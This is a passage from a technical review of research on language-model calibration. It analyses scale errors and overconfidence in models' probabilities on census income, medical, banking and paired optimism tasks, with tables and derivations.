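| Facts given | Base: mean | Base: spread | Base: ECE | Tuned: mean | Tuned: spread | Tuned: ECE |
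|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth, race | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| + household position, type of employer | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| + marital status, sex | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| + age, education | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| + occupation, working hours | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.16 |

Place of birth and race are weak predictors of income, so the right score for most people given only those facts is close to the base rate of 0.37. The base model gave almost exactly that. As it was given more facts, its AUC rose from 0.56 to 0.83 but its scores hardly spread out, so it became increasingly underconfident. The tuned model's scores were already widely spread with four facts, when its AUC was only 0.63. Cruz and colleagues conclude that tuning pushes scores towards the extremes however uncertain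 the outcome is.

The models' mean scores also differed in a way the paper does not discuss. A calibrated model's mean score would be 0.37 however many facts it was given, because the people are the same each time and 37% of them have high incomes. The base model's mean was close to 0.37 at every step, while the tuned model's moved between 0.15 and 0.38. With two facts, the tuned model's mean was 0.22 too low, and its ECE was also 0.22. These figures can match only if nearly all the gaps between scores and frequencies have the same sign, so the tuned model was underpredicting at almost every level. With all ten facts, its mean was only 0.04 too low, and most of the remaining error was overconfidence.

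The wording of the prompt may explain part of the underprediction. According to *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which uses the same income task, the data include only people over 16 who worked at least one hour a week and earned at least 100 dollars. The prompt mentions US residents but not these conditions. A resident known only by race and place of birth could be a child or a pensioner, so a score well below 0.37 is a reasonable answer to the question as asked. When the prompt adds the type of employer, which shows that the person works, the mean score jumps to 0.38. The missing conditions do not explain why the mean fell to 0.27 once the prompt also included sex and marital status.

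### Scale error in the income results

Cruz and colleagues describe their tuned models as overconfident and do not look for scale errors, but their tables imply that several models had them. Since 37% of the respondents had high incomes, a model that favoured "no" for everyone would be right 63% of the time. Changing one of those answers to "yes" adds a correct answer if the person has a high income and removes one otherwise. A model with an accuracy below 63% must therefore be wrong in more than half of its "yes" answers, even though it gave each of those people a score above 0.5.

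Overconfidence alone cannot produce this. The calibration curve of a purely overconfident model crosses the diagonal at 0.5, so among people with higher scores, more than half do have high incomes. Its "yes" answers are right more often than not, just less often than the scores imply. When a model ranks people well but its accuracy is far below 63%, its scores as a whole must be too high. These are the clearest cases:

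| Model | Score | AUC | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, tuned | Token probability | 0.84 | 37% | 0.61 |
| Gemma 7B, tuned | Stated probability | 0.78 | 42% | 0.33 |
| Yi 34B, tuned | Stated probability | 0.80 | 48% | 0.22 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | Token probability | 0.81 | 38% | 0.25 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | Stated probability | 0.82 | 54% | 0.27 |

The tuned Gemma 7B is the extreme case. Its accuracy of 37% means it favoured "yes" for practically everyone, as Cruz and colleagues note. Its ECE was 0.61, so if all its scores were too high, their mean was about 0.98. The scores differed only slightly from one another, yet they ranked people about as well as the best models' scores did.

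Yi 34B overpredicted, though its scores may also have been overconfident. Its accuracy was 15 points below 63%, so for every 100 people, its wrong "yes" answers outnumbered its right ones by 15. If it found all 37 high earners, it also answered "yes" for 52 of the other 63 people. As long as higher scores go with a higher chance of a high income, an AUC of 0.80 is compatible with this accuracy only if more than 80 of the 100 people received scores above 0.5, so the model can't have missed many of the high earners. The mean score was therefore above 0.40, compared with a true rate of 0.37, and the ECE limits it to 0.59 at most.

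Of the 36 income results (18 models, two kinds of score), 14 have an accuracy below 63%, three of them by only one or two points. This test doesn't detect underprediction, because a model that favours "no" for everyone reaches 63%, so the true number of scale errors could be higher. Scale errors also occurred on other tasks. The tuned Gemma 2B's token probabilities had an ECE of 0.70 and an accuracy of 30% on public health insurance, and an ECE of 0.73 and an accuracy of 27% on moving house. In both tasks, the model must have treated the rarer answer as almost certain for nearly everyone.

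### Why the summary measures missed it

On income, tuning raised the ECE of the token probabilities by an average of 0.12 over the eight pairs, but this rise mostly reflects overprediction rather than growing overconfidence. Without the two Gemma models, whose tuned versions favoured "yes" for everyone, the average rise is only 0.02. The other models' scores did change a great deal, from too close together to too far apart, but ECE does not distinguish between these opposite errors.

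Confidence bias distinguishes overconfidence from overprediction, and it is the paper's main evidence for overconfidence. However, its chart covers only 12 models and leaves out the Gemma and Yi families, which include the clearest cases of overprediction. Oddly, the base Llama 3 8B appears among the overconfident tuned models, just below the tuned Llama 3 70B. Its accuracy of 38% shows that nearly all its scores were above 0.5, where confidence bias equals signed calibration error, so its apparent overconfidence is overprediction.

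A scale error also may not show up in the chart. The tuned Llama 3 8B's stated probabilities had an ECE of 0.23, but their confidence bias was lower than GPT-4o mini's, which was at most 0.05 because confidence bias never exceeds the ECE. Overconfident and underconfident gaps must have largely cancelled out, as they do when a model's probabilities are too high on both sides of 0.5, or too low on both sides. The signed calibration error would have shown which of these happened, but Cruz and colleagues report it only as a difference between racial groups, which removes any error the groups share.

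The finding about tuned models still holds. After tuning, Llama 3 70B and the Mixtral models were much more confident but not much better at ranking people, and scale error cannot explain the polarised scores. But the census results contain both scale error and overconfidence, and only some of the models are overconfident.

### Differences between racial groups

Cruz and colleagues compared the income scores of Asian, Black and white respondents, the three largest groups in the data. The tuned Mixtral 8x22B had the widest gap. On average, it scored Black people 0.17 lower than Asian people with the same actual chance of a high income. The gap was 0.13 for the tuned Yi 34B and much smaller for most other models. If a lender used such scores to approve loans, Black applicants would need a better chance of a high income than Asian applicants to get the same result. If the scores instead predicted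 reoffending, a group would benefit from scores that were too low.

A model that treats all groups alike can still give one group scores that are too low on average. An overconfident model overrates people with high scores and underrates people with low scores, so a group with more low earners gets scores that are too low overall. An underconfident model does the reverse. In line with this, the signed errors of the tuned models (other than Gemma) disadvantaged Black respondents relative to white respondents, while those of the base models favoured Black respondents.

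This can't explain the gaps of 0.17 and 0.13, because those are between people with the same actual chance of a high income. Removing race from the description wouldn't necessarily close them either. Of the ten facts, race had the least influence on how well the models ranked people, and the other facts may carry much of the same information. Numeric prompting narrowed the differences for GPT-4o mini. Cruz and colleagues advise against using any of these scores for important decisions without fully checking how they treat different groups.

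### Later models

The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier. The documentation for *Folktexts*, the software the researchers publish under the account socialfoundations, now includes instructions for an experimental version for reasoning models, with Qwen3-4B as the example, but no results. Ren and colleagues included all five census tasks among their 31 datasets, but their models were also from the GPT-4o generation or earlier.

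The largest later study to use folktexts, *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, ran 50 language models on six prediction tasks with four versions of the prompt. It found that different models make similar decisions about the same people, but that few people are rejected by all of them. It did not study calibration, and its method would hide most scale errors. The example commands in its code, socialfoundations' *Monoculture and Multiplicity*, use 2,000 known cases to choose the threshold above which a score counts as "yes", instead of fixing it at 0.5. If all of a model's scores are too high, the threshold rises with them.

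Outside the census, *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) used GPT-4o to infer the racial group of Florida voters from their names, which also leave the outcome uncertain. The token probabilities had an ECE of 0.16, close to the same model's 0.18 on income. The paper calls these probabilities overconfident.

The closest evidence on current models comes from *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026). It tested 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 32 tasks from six US household surveys, such as predicting a family's spending or whether an unemployed person would find work. On numerical tasks, the best language model had 12% less error than a baseline that repeated the household's last known figure, while decision trees trained on the survey data had 19% less. The language models consistently overestimated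 the outcomes on some tasks and underestimated them on others, which shows that newer models still get the general level wrong. Many of these predictions are amounts of money rather than probabilities, so they are not a direct test of calibration.

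## Predictions on 31 datasets

The census results don't show whether scale errors are common or limited to a few models and to questions about life in the United States. Ren and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models on 31 datasets, only five of which are the census tasks. The rest cover subjects such as flight delays, taxi rides, spam, heart disease and deaths in hospital. A model's scores for a task were often nearly all too high or nearly all too low. Ren and colleagues present this as evidence against the earlier finding of overconfidence.

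### From 31 datasets to 316 tasks

Each dataset is a table with one row per case and a column to predict. Ren and colleagues took 1,000 random rows from each, or all the rows if there were fewer, and turned them into text with folktexts, the software from the census study. The prompt describes the dataset, lists the facts in the row and asks a question with two lettered answers. The model must reply with a single letter, and the scores are token probabilities.

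The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the first version of Mistral 7B. In a separate prompt, each model also gave its best guess and stated the probability that the guess was right. Ren and colleagues used these probabilities to predict how well a model would do on a task, but not for the calibration curves.

To obtain more tasks, they had the models predict other columns too. For example, a table of patients' ages, weights and diagnoses can be used to test whether a model can predict weight from age. For columns of numbers, the models predicted which side of the median the value fell on. For columns of categories, they predicted whether the row had the most common one. Using up to ten columns from each dataset gave 285 extra tasks, for a total of 316. The calibration results cover only the 31 original tasks.

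### Good ranking, wrong scale

The appendix lists the AUC and ECE for every model and dataset. In summary:

| Model | Median AUC | Range of AUC | Median ECE | Datasets with an ECE of 0.2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.82 | 0.49–1.00 | 0.17 | 13 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.72 | 0.43–0.91 | 0.24 | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.35–0.94 | 0.17 | 12 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.67 | 0.27–0.96 | 0.21 | 16 |

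On income, GPT-4o had an AUC of 0.88 and an ECE of 0.17, close to the 0.87 and 0.18 in the census study, so the two studies seem to be measuring the same thing.

GPT-4o ranked cases better than GPT-4o mini on 27 of the 31 datasets, but it had a lower ECE on only 20. On some tasks the gap between ranking and calibration was very large. Each cell below gives the AUC and then the ECE:

| Task | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
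|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a breast mass malignant? | 0.99 / 0.04 | 0.81 / 0.57 | 0.94 / 0.43 | 0.96 / 0.40 |
| Will a critically ill patient die in hospital? | 0.92 / 0.09 | 0.89 / 0.14 | 0.86 / 0.30 | 0.72 / 0.54 |
| Will a bank customer open a term deposit? | 0.85 / 0.46 | 0.68 / 0.11 | 0.55 / 0.09 | 0.56 / 0.17 |
| Does a person have diabetes, judging by lifestyle? | 0.72 / 0.54 | 0.66 / 0.31 | 0.71 / 0.50 | 0.69 / 0.28 |
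| Which of two varieties is a rice grain? | 0.50 / 0.04 | 0.49 / 0.31 | 0.60 / 0.29 | 0.27 / 0.06 |

Llama and Mistral ranked breast masses almost as well as GPT-4o, but their scores were off by 0.43 and 0.40 on average, compared with 0.04 for GPT-4o. On bank deposits, GPT-4o was the best at ranking customers but by far the worst calibrated. On rice grains, it was well calibrated but could not tell the varieties apart at all. Mistral usually ranked the grains the wrong way round, with an AUC of 0.27.

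Ranking and calibration were somewhat related, at least for GPT-4o. Its median ECE was 0.13 on the 13 datasets where its AUC was 0.85 or more, and 0.25 on the other 18. But a user could not have told from good ranking alone whether GPT-4o's ECE on a task was 0.04 or 0.46.

### Curves on one side of the diagonal

For each model, Ren and colleagues plotted 31 calibration curves and coloured those that lay consistently on one side of the diagonal. They counted a curve as consistently below if it was on average 0.2 below the diagonal and no point was more than 0.1 above it, and they used the reverse rule for curves consistently above. A coloured curve can therefore cross the diagonal, but by no more than 0.1.

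The paper says that curves "often" lie on one side but gives no count. The ECE values suggest a rough upper limit. If the rule's average weights each point by its number of cases, a curve can be 0.2 off in one direction only if its ECE is at least 0.2. At most 59 of the 124 curves could then qualify: 13 for GPT-4o, 18 for GPT-4o mini, 12 for Llama and 16 for Mistral. If every point has the same weight, this limit doesn't strictly hold.

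Chance also affects which curves qualify. With 1,000 cases and scores that cluster near 0 and 1, the points in the middle of a curve may be based on few cases. If the true frequency is 0.5, a point based on 20 cases will be off by more than 0.1 about a quarter of the time. One such point on the wrong side is enough to disqualify a curve, so the rule could miss some real scale errors.

### A judge with both errors

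The rule has a more basic problem, because an overconfident judge can also have a one-sided curve. Suppose judge C combines the errors of judges A and B from the opening section, with a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of $-\ln 3$. When judge C gives a probability of 0.9, the stated odds are 9 to 1, but the actual odds are even.

| Score given | Outcome occurs for judge A | Outcome occurs for judge B | Outcome occurs for judge C |
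|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 25% | 3.6% | 10% |

Judge C's curve crosses the diagonal at a score of 0.1. Below that score, the curve is at most 0.03 above the diagonal, so it looks like simple overprediction even when the scores cover the whole range.

At ten evenly spaced points from 0.05 to 0.95, judge A's curve is on average neither above nor below the diagonal, so it doesn't qualify under the colouring rule. Judge C's curve is 0.22 below on average and does qualify. Judge B's is only 0.18 below, so it doesn't qualify, even though B has a pure scale error and C is also overconfident. With these points, a judge whose only error is overprediction would need odds about 3.5 times too high to qualify. The rule therefore detects large one-sided errors, regardless of the mix of scale error and overconfidence that causes them.

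The difference matters when correcting the scores. Dividing judge C's odds by 3 removes the scale error and turns scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 into 0.75, 0.25 and 0.036. The middle score is now right, but the top one is still too high (the outcome occurs 50% of the time) and the bottom one is now too low (it occurs 10% of the time). The judge was already overconfident before the correction, but at the bottom score the scale error had cancelled out the overconfidence.

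Fitting the intercept and slope together would recover both of judge C's errors, but fitting only the intercept with the slope held at 1, as many medical studies do, would not. With equal numbers of the three scores, that second method would give an intercept of about −1.56, which implies that the odds are 4.8 times too high instead of 3 times. Ren and colleagues fit neither the intercept nor the slope, so readers can't tell from their curves how much of each error a model makes.

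### Does the finding contradict overconfidence?

Ren and colleagues state their conclusion in two ways, and the first fits the evidence better. In the introduction they report scale errors "beyond overconfidence", which suggests an addition to the earlier work. In the results they say that their findings "contradict prior notions of overconfidence", and that models instead struggle to match their scores to how common the outcome is.

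The appendix does contain strong evidence that overconfidence can't explain everything. A purely overconfident model's favoured answer is right more often than not at every score, so no other cut-off would increase its accuracy. So if the model ranks cases well, it must also have a high accuracy. And since confidence can't exceed 1, its ECE can't exceed 1 − accuracy. Together these facts limit the ECE that overconfidence alone can produce:

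$$\text{ECE}\le\frac{s}{1+s},\qquad s=\sqrt{2\,(1-\text{AUC})}.$$

To derive the limit, let $J$ be the largest difference, at any cut-off, between the share of cases with the outcome that score above it and the share of cases without the outcome that do. The AUC is at most $1-(1-J)^2/2$, so $1-J$ is at most $s$. Let $m$ be the share of cases with the more common answer. The best cut-off is right at least $m$ of the time, because a cut-off can be set to give every case the more common answer, and also at least $1-ms$ of the time. The larger of these two bounds is smallest when they are equal, at $m=1/(1+s)$, so accuracy at the best cut-off is never below $1/(1+s)$.

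Llama's AUC of 0.94 on breast masses gives a limit of 0.25, but its ECE was 0.43. Among the results with an AUC above 0.5, 13 exceed their limits: four each for GPT-4o mini and Mistral, three for GPT-4o and two for Llama. The test assumes the worst possible base rate and complete certainty in every answer, so the true number of results that overconfidence can't explain is probably higher.

Some of the 13 could be cases of underconfidence. If a model ranked breast masses almost perfectly but gave them all scores close to 0.5, its ECE could be nearly 0.5. But GPT-4o mini on breast masses (0.57), GPT-4o on diabetes (0.54) and Mistral on hospital deaths (0.54) have ECEs above 0.5, which neither overconfidence nor underconfidence can produce alone. All three have AUCs above 0.7, so the models ranked cases fairly well and their large errors must have been mostly in one direction, which makes these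 clear scale errors.

The same study also provides evidence of overconfidence. On the tasks where GPT-4o mini seemed likely to rank cases best, its scores clustered near 0 and 1, the polarised pattern that Cruz and colleagues had found on census data. Ren and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.84 on tasks where the standard deviation of its scores was at least 0.4. A calibrated model that gave half the cases 0.9 and the other half 0.1 would have a standard deviation of 0.4 and an AUC of 0.90. So on at least some of these tasks, GPT-4o mini's scores were probably further apart than its ability to rank cases justified.

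The two findings are therefore compatible. The census results already included scale errors that Cruz and colleagues did not look for. Ren and colleagues showed that such errors also occur in medicine, banking and transport, but they did not show that the models were free of overconfidence.

It is also unclear how far the scale errors reflect flaws in the models. The share of spam in a collection of emails depends on who put the collection together, and it can't be determined from a single email. Unless the dataset description gives this base rate, a model has to estimate it. A wrong estimate would make all the scores too high or too low, even if the model interpreted every email correctly.

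### Leaving out the doubtful cases

Ren and colleagues tested whether scores on the wrong scale can still help a user decide which answers to trust. They used the AUC for right answers, as Plaut and colleagues did on exam questions. The AUC ranged from about 0.4 to almost 0.9, depending on the task, and was higher where the model ranked the cases well. Ren and colleagues conclude that confidence can help users decide when to ignore a model's answer, even if the scores are badly distorted.

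Part of this relationship is arithmetic. If every score for a task is above 0.5, the model's confidence is the score itself and the model is right exactly when the outcome occurs, so this AUC equals the ordinary one. The two are also equal if every score is below 0.5. So if a model has a severe scale error but ranks cases well, its confidence will automatically seem to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

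A user who leaves out such a model's most uncertain cases may leave out the wrong ones. Suppose an outcome is rare but all the scores lie between 0.55 and 0.95. The people with scores near 0.55 are the least likely to have the outcome, and a model with the right scale would give them probabilities near 0. But because their scores are close to 0.5, they look like the most uncertain cases, and the user would leave out the easiest ones.

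A smaller scale error can make confidence useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Judge B gives a disease probability of 0.9 to patients who test positive and 0.1 to those who test negative, so its confidence is 0.9 for everyone. The AUC for right answers is therefore 0.5, although the AUC for the disease is 0.90. The negative answers are right 96% of the time and the positive ones only 75%. If judge B divided all the odds by 3, its confidence would match these accuracies, and the AUC for right answers would rise to 0.75.

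### Screening tasks without known outcomes

People often use a language model because they have no outcome data, but without outcomes they can't calculate an AUC. Ren and colleagues therefore compared eight signals that might show in advance whether a model will rank cases well on a task.

The models' assessments of their own performance were not reliable. Each model was given a description of the task and asked to predict its own AUC or rate its own skill. GPT-4o's answers had some relation to its results, but the smaller models' answers had almost none.

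Testing the model on other columns of the same table didn't work well either. If a survey lacks a question about voting, for instance, a researcher might test whether the model can predict the answers to the questions it does contain. But only 19% of the variation in AUC for GPT-4o mini, and 13% for Llama, was between datasets. The rest was between columns of the same dataset. Part of the variation arises because some columns are harder for any method to predict. When Ren and colleagues divided each AUC by that of XGBoost, the decision-tree program, the share between datasets rose to 53% for GPT-4o mini and 48% for Llama. The models do seem to predict some subjects better than others, but a good result on one column is still weak evidence that they will predict another well.

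The standard deviation of the model's scores was the best of the eight signals. Across the 31 original tasks, it accounted for 61% of the variation in GPT-4o's AUC and 27% in Llama's. For GPT-4o mini, raising the minimum standard deviation to 0.4 raised the average AUC from 0.72 to 0.84. This is probably because a model with no useful knowledge about a task often gives nearly everyone the same score. In an extreme case from *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2026), a model gave a confidence of 0.937 for every patient but was right about only 68% of them.

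Ren and colleagues predicted a task's AUC somewhat better, particularly for Llama, when they trained XGBoost on the full distribution of scores. GPT-4o mini tended to do well when its scores formed two groups near 0 and 1, and Llama when its scores were spread broadly, so a cut-off chosen for one model may not suit another. Some tasks with widely spread scores had poor AUCs. Ren and colleagues recommend the method only for setting priorities or ruling out unpromising tasks.

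None of this tests calibration. Adding 0.2 to every score would leave the standard deviation unchanged, so a task can pass the screen with a serious scale error. Overconfidence increases the spread, so it could help a task pass. Comparing the mean score with a known base rate is a better check for scale error, and it doesn't require outcomes for individual cases.

### Limits and later tests

All four models were instruction-tuned, and the study includes none of their base versions, so it can't show whether tuning causes or worsens scale errors. Ren and colleagues published the paper in November 2025, but the models date from 2023 and 2024. Because the calibration curves use token probabilities, they don't show what happens when a user asks a chatbot for a number. Numeric prompting greatly reduced overconfidence on census data, but some of the stated probabilities still had scale errors.

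The order of the answers could also affect the predictions, because the printed prompt always lists the positive answer under A. A model biased toward A would then overpredict on every task. By default, folktexts corrects for answer order, but Ren and colleagues don't say whether they kept this setting. Even if they turned it off, a bias toward A could explain only the curves below the diagonal, not those above it.

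The models may also have seen these public datasets in training. Ren and colleagues argue that the models had not memorised whole rows, because their results varied so much between columns of the same table. Later evidence on ranking is mostly reassuring. Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Even Need More Data?*, tested five language models on 24 established datasets and eight released after October 2024. GPT-4o mini's average AUC was 0.73 on the old datasets and 0.66 on the new ones. But TabPFN-3 Plus, a program for tables that learned each task from 16 labelled examples, also did worse on the new data, which suggests that GPT-4o mini's AUC fell because the new tasks were harder. A separate check for memorisation flagged two of the 24 older datasets.

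These AUCs may slightly overstate how well the models rank cases. When a model ranked cases worse than chance, Grushina and colleagues reversed the ranking, so an AUC of 0.27 would count as 0.73. Someone without outcome data would not know to reverse it. The comparison also covers only ranking, so it can't confirm the scale errors.

More direct support comes from Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*. They gave Qwen3-8B, a newer model than those in the 31-dataset study, the hospital discharge summaries of patients with 11 types of cancer. The model had to predict whether each patient would die within 90 days, and the researchers took the score from its token probabilities. They tried two wordings of the question:

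| | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| Mean AUC | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Patients with a score of at least 0.5 | 69% | 36% |
| Patients who died | 16% | 16% |
| Accuracy | 47% | 75% |

With the first wording, even if every patient who died had a score of 0.5 or more, fewer than one in four of the patients with such scores died. If the model were only overconfident, at least half of them would have died. The scores were therefore on the wrong scale, although they ranked patients well. The second wording reduced the problem, but predicting survival for every patient would still have been more accurate, at 84%.

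Zhan and colleagues then used patients with known outcomes to choose a new cut-off for each type of cancer. With the second wording, accuracy on other patients rose to 86.5%, without any change to the model or its scores. A new cut-off works equally well whether or not the scores are too spread out, so this improvement doesn't rule out overconfidence.

Scale errors can also occur when a model ranks cases poorly. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026), GPT-4.1 predicted whether learners would get each step of a problem right. Its probabilities were too high by 0.33 on average, and by 0.47 when it had more context about the learner's work. The extra context improved its ranking only modestly.

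## What pushes the probabilities up or down

Ren and colleagues tested only tuned models, so they could not show whether tuning moves all of a model's probabilities for a task up or down. Cho and Koshiyama included base models in *OptimismBench*, a benchmark from July 2026. They asked models for the probability of an outcome and, in a separate prompt, for the probability of its opposite. The two answers should add up to 100%, so the test doesn't require data on which outcomes occurred.

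### An outcome and its opposite

The main test has 60 invented scenarios. In one, a student has attended most classes before an exam but still finds some topics unfamiliar. The model states the probability that the student passes and, separately, the probability that the student does not pass. The score for each pair is called Skew:

$$\text{Skew}=P(\text{success})-\bigl(100-P(\text{failure})\bigr)=P(\text{success})+P(\text{failure})-100 .$$

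Cho and Koshiyama interpret a positive Skew as optimism and a negative one as pessimism. By that standard, 14 of the 16 models were optimistic, from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for Zhipu's small model GLM-4.7-flash. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7). Across 17 models and questions in six languages, Skew varied 4.7 times as much between models as between languages.

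Skew can't measure optimism, because it treats the questions about success and failure symmetrically. A model that gives 70% for success and 30% for failure when the true chances are 50–50 is optimistic, yet its Skew is zero. A model that gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure has a Skew of −15, which counts as pessimism, even though its probability of success is almost five times its probability of failure.

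To see what Skew does measure, let $p$ be the true chance of success in percent. Let $t$ be the model's tilt towards good outcomes and $u$ the amount by which it overstates whatever it is asked about. Then

$$P(\text{success})=p+t+u,\qquad P(\text{failure})=(100-p)-t+u,\qquad \text{Skew}=2u .$$

The tilt cancels out because exactly one of the two outcomes must occur, so the observed frequency over both questions is always 50%. Half the Skew is therefore the signed calibration error over the pair, which makes the benchmark a good test of overprediction. On average, GLM-4.7-flash's probabilities were 8.3 points too high and Claude Sonnet 4.6's were 3.9 points too low.

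Separate averages for the two questions, which Cho and Koshiyama give for six models, show how little optimism has to do with it. The last column below averages $P(\text{success})$ with $100-P(\text{failure})$, which removes $u$ and leaves the tilt in:

| Model | Success | Failure | Skew | Chance of success with $u$ removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49.4 |
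| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 46.7 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51.3 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47.3 |

With $u$ removed, the six models differ by only five points. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1, which the benchmark classes as optimistic, give success a slightly lower probability than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which it classes as pessimistic. These results can't show whether any of the models overestimates success, because the students are invented and have no pass rate to compare with.

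### Yes-bias

An obvious explanation for a positive Skew is yes-bias, or acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a question suggests. Cho and Koshiyama write that the paired design separates the bias they measure from acquiescence and sycophancy. They did test for sycophancy, by changing the subject of the scenario from "a person" to "you" or "a close friend", and the estimates moved by less than two points in the two models they tried.

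They have no such test for acquiescence. Instead, they look at the two questions separately, and for GPT-5.4 mini they conclude that the Skew reflects "joint inflation, not directional optimism". With that conclusion they concede the point for this model, and it follows algebraically for all the models, because a yes-bias in stated probabilities is a positive $u$.

However, models that overstate probabilities do not give high numbers for every kind of question. In a pilot with seven models and ten scenarios, Cho and Koshiyama asked each model how strongly it would recommend an action and, separately, how strongly it would recommend the alternative, both from 0 to 100. For six of the seven models, the two ratings added up to 13 to 70 points less than 100. The same models had overstated probabilities.

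Human judgement offers a partial comparison. Support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler put forward in 1994 and Cho and Koshiyama cite, holds that people judge a probability by weighing the support for one hypothesis against the support for its alternative:

$$P(A\text{ rather than }B)=\frac{s(A)}{s(A)+s(B)} .$$

Swapping $A$ and $B$ gives a second probability, and the two always add up to 1. If the theory is right, people's probabilities for passing and not passing should therefore add up to 100%, and a Skew of +10 does not copy the human pattern. In the theory, totals exceed 100% only with three or more possibilities, because people give "all the others" less support as a group than they would give its members one by one. Suppose four answers each have a support of 1, but any three grouped together get 2 instead of 3. Each answer then has a judged probability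 of 1/3, and the four add up to 133%. In the exam studies, tuned models' probabilities for the four multiple-choice options also added up to far more than 100%. Support theory could describe that result, but it doesn't explain the two-way Skew.

The overstatement disappeared when the prompt gave the probability. Cho and Koshiyama included 15 such items, among them a graduate programme with a 25% acceptance rate and a fair die landing above 4. Every model gave the right figure for both questions, so the average Skew was zero. The models can evidently subtract from 100, and their errors arise when they have to estimate a probability themselves. This fits the idea that scale errors come from a poor guess at the base rate. But these items contain only the base rate, so they don't show that a model would use it properly when it also had to weigh facts about an individual. The business students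 in Brenner and colleagues' simulated market found that difficult.

### The same models before and after tuning

Cho and Koshiyama also compared 11 base models with their tuned versions. These are the Skews:

| Model | Base | Tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
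| Qwen3 14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

Tuning lowered the Skew of all five Qwen models and raised that of all four Llama models. Gemma 2 2B changed the most, with its probabilities going from about 9 points too low on average to 18 points too high. Some of the base figures are unreliable, because the two larger Llama base models gave a usable answer only about 60% of the time and the Mistral base model only 11%. Still, these results are the best evidence that tuning can shift the whole level of a model's probabilities, and they show that the direction depends on who did the tuning.

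Cho and Koshiyama hypothesize that the model families differ because Qwen's developers rewarded truthfulness and robustness, Llama's developers rewarded helpfulness, and Gemma 2 learned from the outputs of a larger conversational model. They propose testing these explanations by examining the reward models, which score responses during training.

### Position, words and labels

A model can also favour an answer for reasons that have nothing to do with its content. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) tests this with problems whose text determines the right probabilities. Most of them involve drawing marbles from a bag. If a bag holds 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones and one is drawn at random, the model should give "red" a probability of just over 50% as the next word, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%.

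The marble test has 165,000 problems, which combine different numbers, sentences and ordered pairs of colours. The prompts told the tuned models to match their probabilities to the numbers. All 12 tuned models did worse than a simple rule that always gives 70% to the more numerous colour. The order of the colours often mattered more than the counts. When the text mentioned purple before white, GPT-4o mini gave most of the probability to purple in all 100 variants, whichever colour was more numerous. *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), a follow-up from Kensho, where much of the team works, reports that with white first, the model favoured the more numerous colour in 99 of 100 variants. Llama 3.1 8B tended to favour the second colour. Lovering and colleagues also cite an earlier study of coin flips, in which models leaned towards heads and whichever side the prompt mentioned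 first.

The follow-up tested newer models with their reasoning switched off and found extreme versions of two different errors. GPT-5.2 was overconfident. It always favoured the more numerous colour, turning a small difference in the evidence into near-certainty. GPT-4.1 mini almost always favoured the first colour, a preference that had nothing to do with the evidence.

A fixed preference of this kind adds a constant to the log-odds. To obtain probabilities, a language model first computes a number for each token, called a logit, and makes the token's probability proportional to $e^{\text{logit}}$. Suppose the logits of the two answer letters differ by $d$ because of the facts of the case, and the letter A gets an extra $c$ whatever it stands for. If A means "yes", then

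$$\ln\frac{r}{1-r}=d+c .$$

If a user always lists "yes" under A, the log-odds are $d+c$. This is a pure scale error, with a calibration slope of 1 and an intercept of $-c$ if $d$ is right. If A means "no", the log-odds are $d-c$, so averaging the log-odds from both orders gives exactly $d$. Folktexts averages the probabilities instead, which removes the scale error but pulls scores towards 0.5. For example, if $d=c=\ln 4$, the right score is 0.8, but the two orders give 0.94 and 0.50, which average to 0.72.

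Swapping the letters can't remove a preference for the answer itself, such as one for the word "yes" or for the outcome named in the question, because its constant has the same sign in both orders. To remove that preference, a user has to reverse the question, as *OptimismBench* does. Even then, a real bias towards good outcomes or a wrong base rate would remain.

### How rewards change the odds

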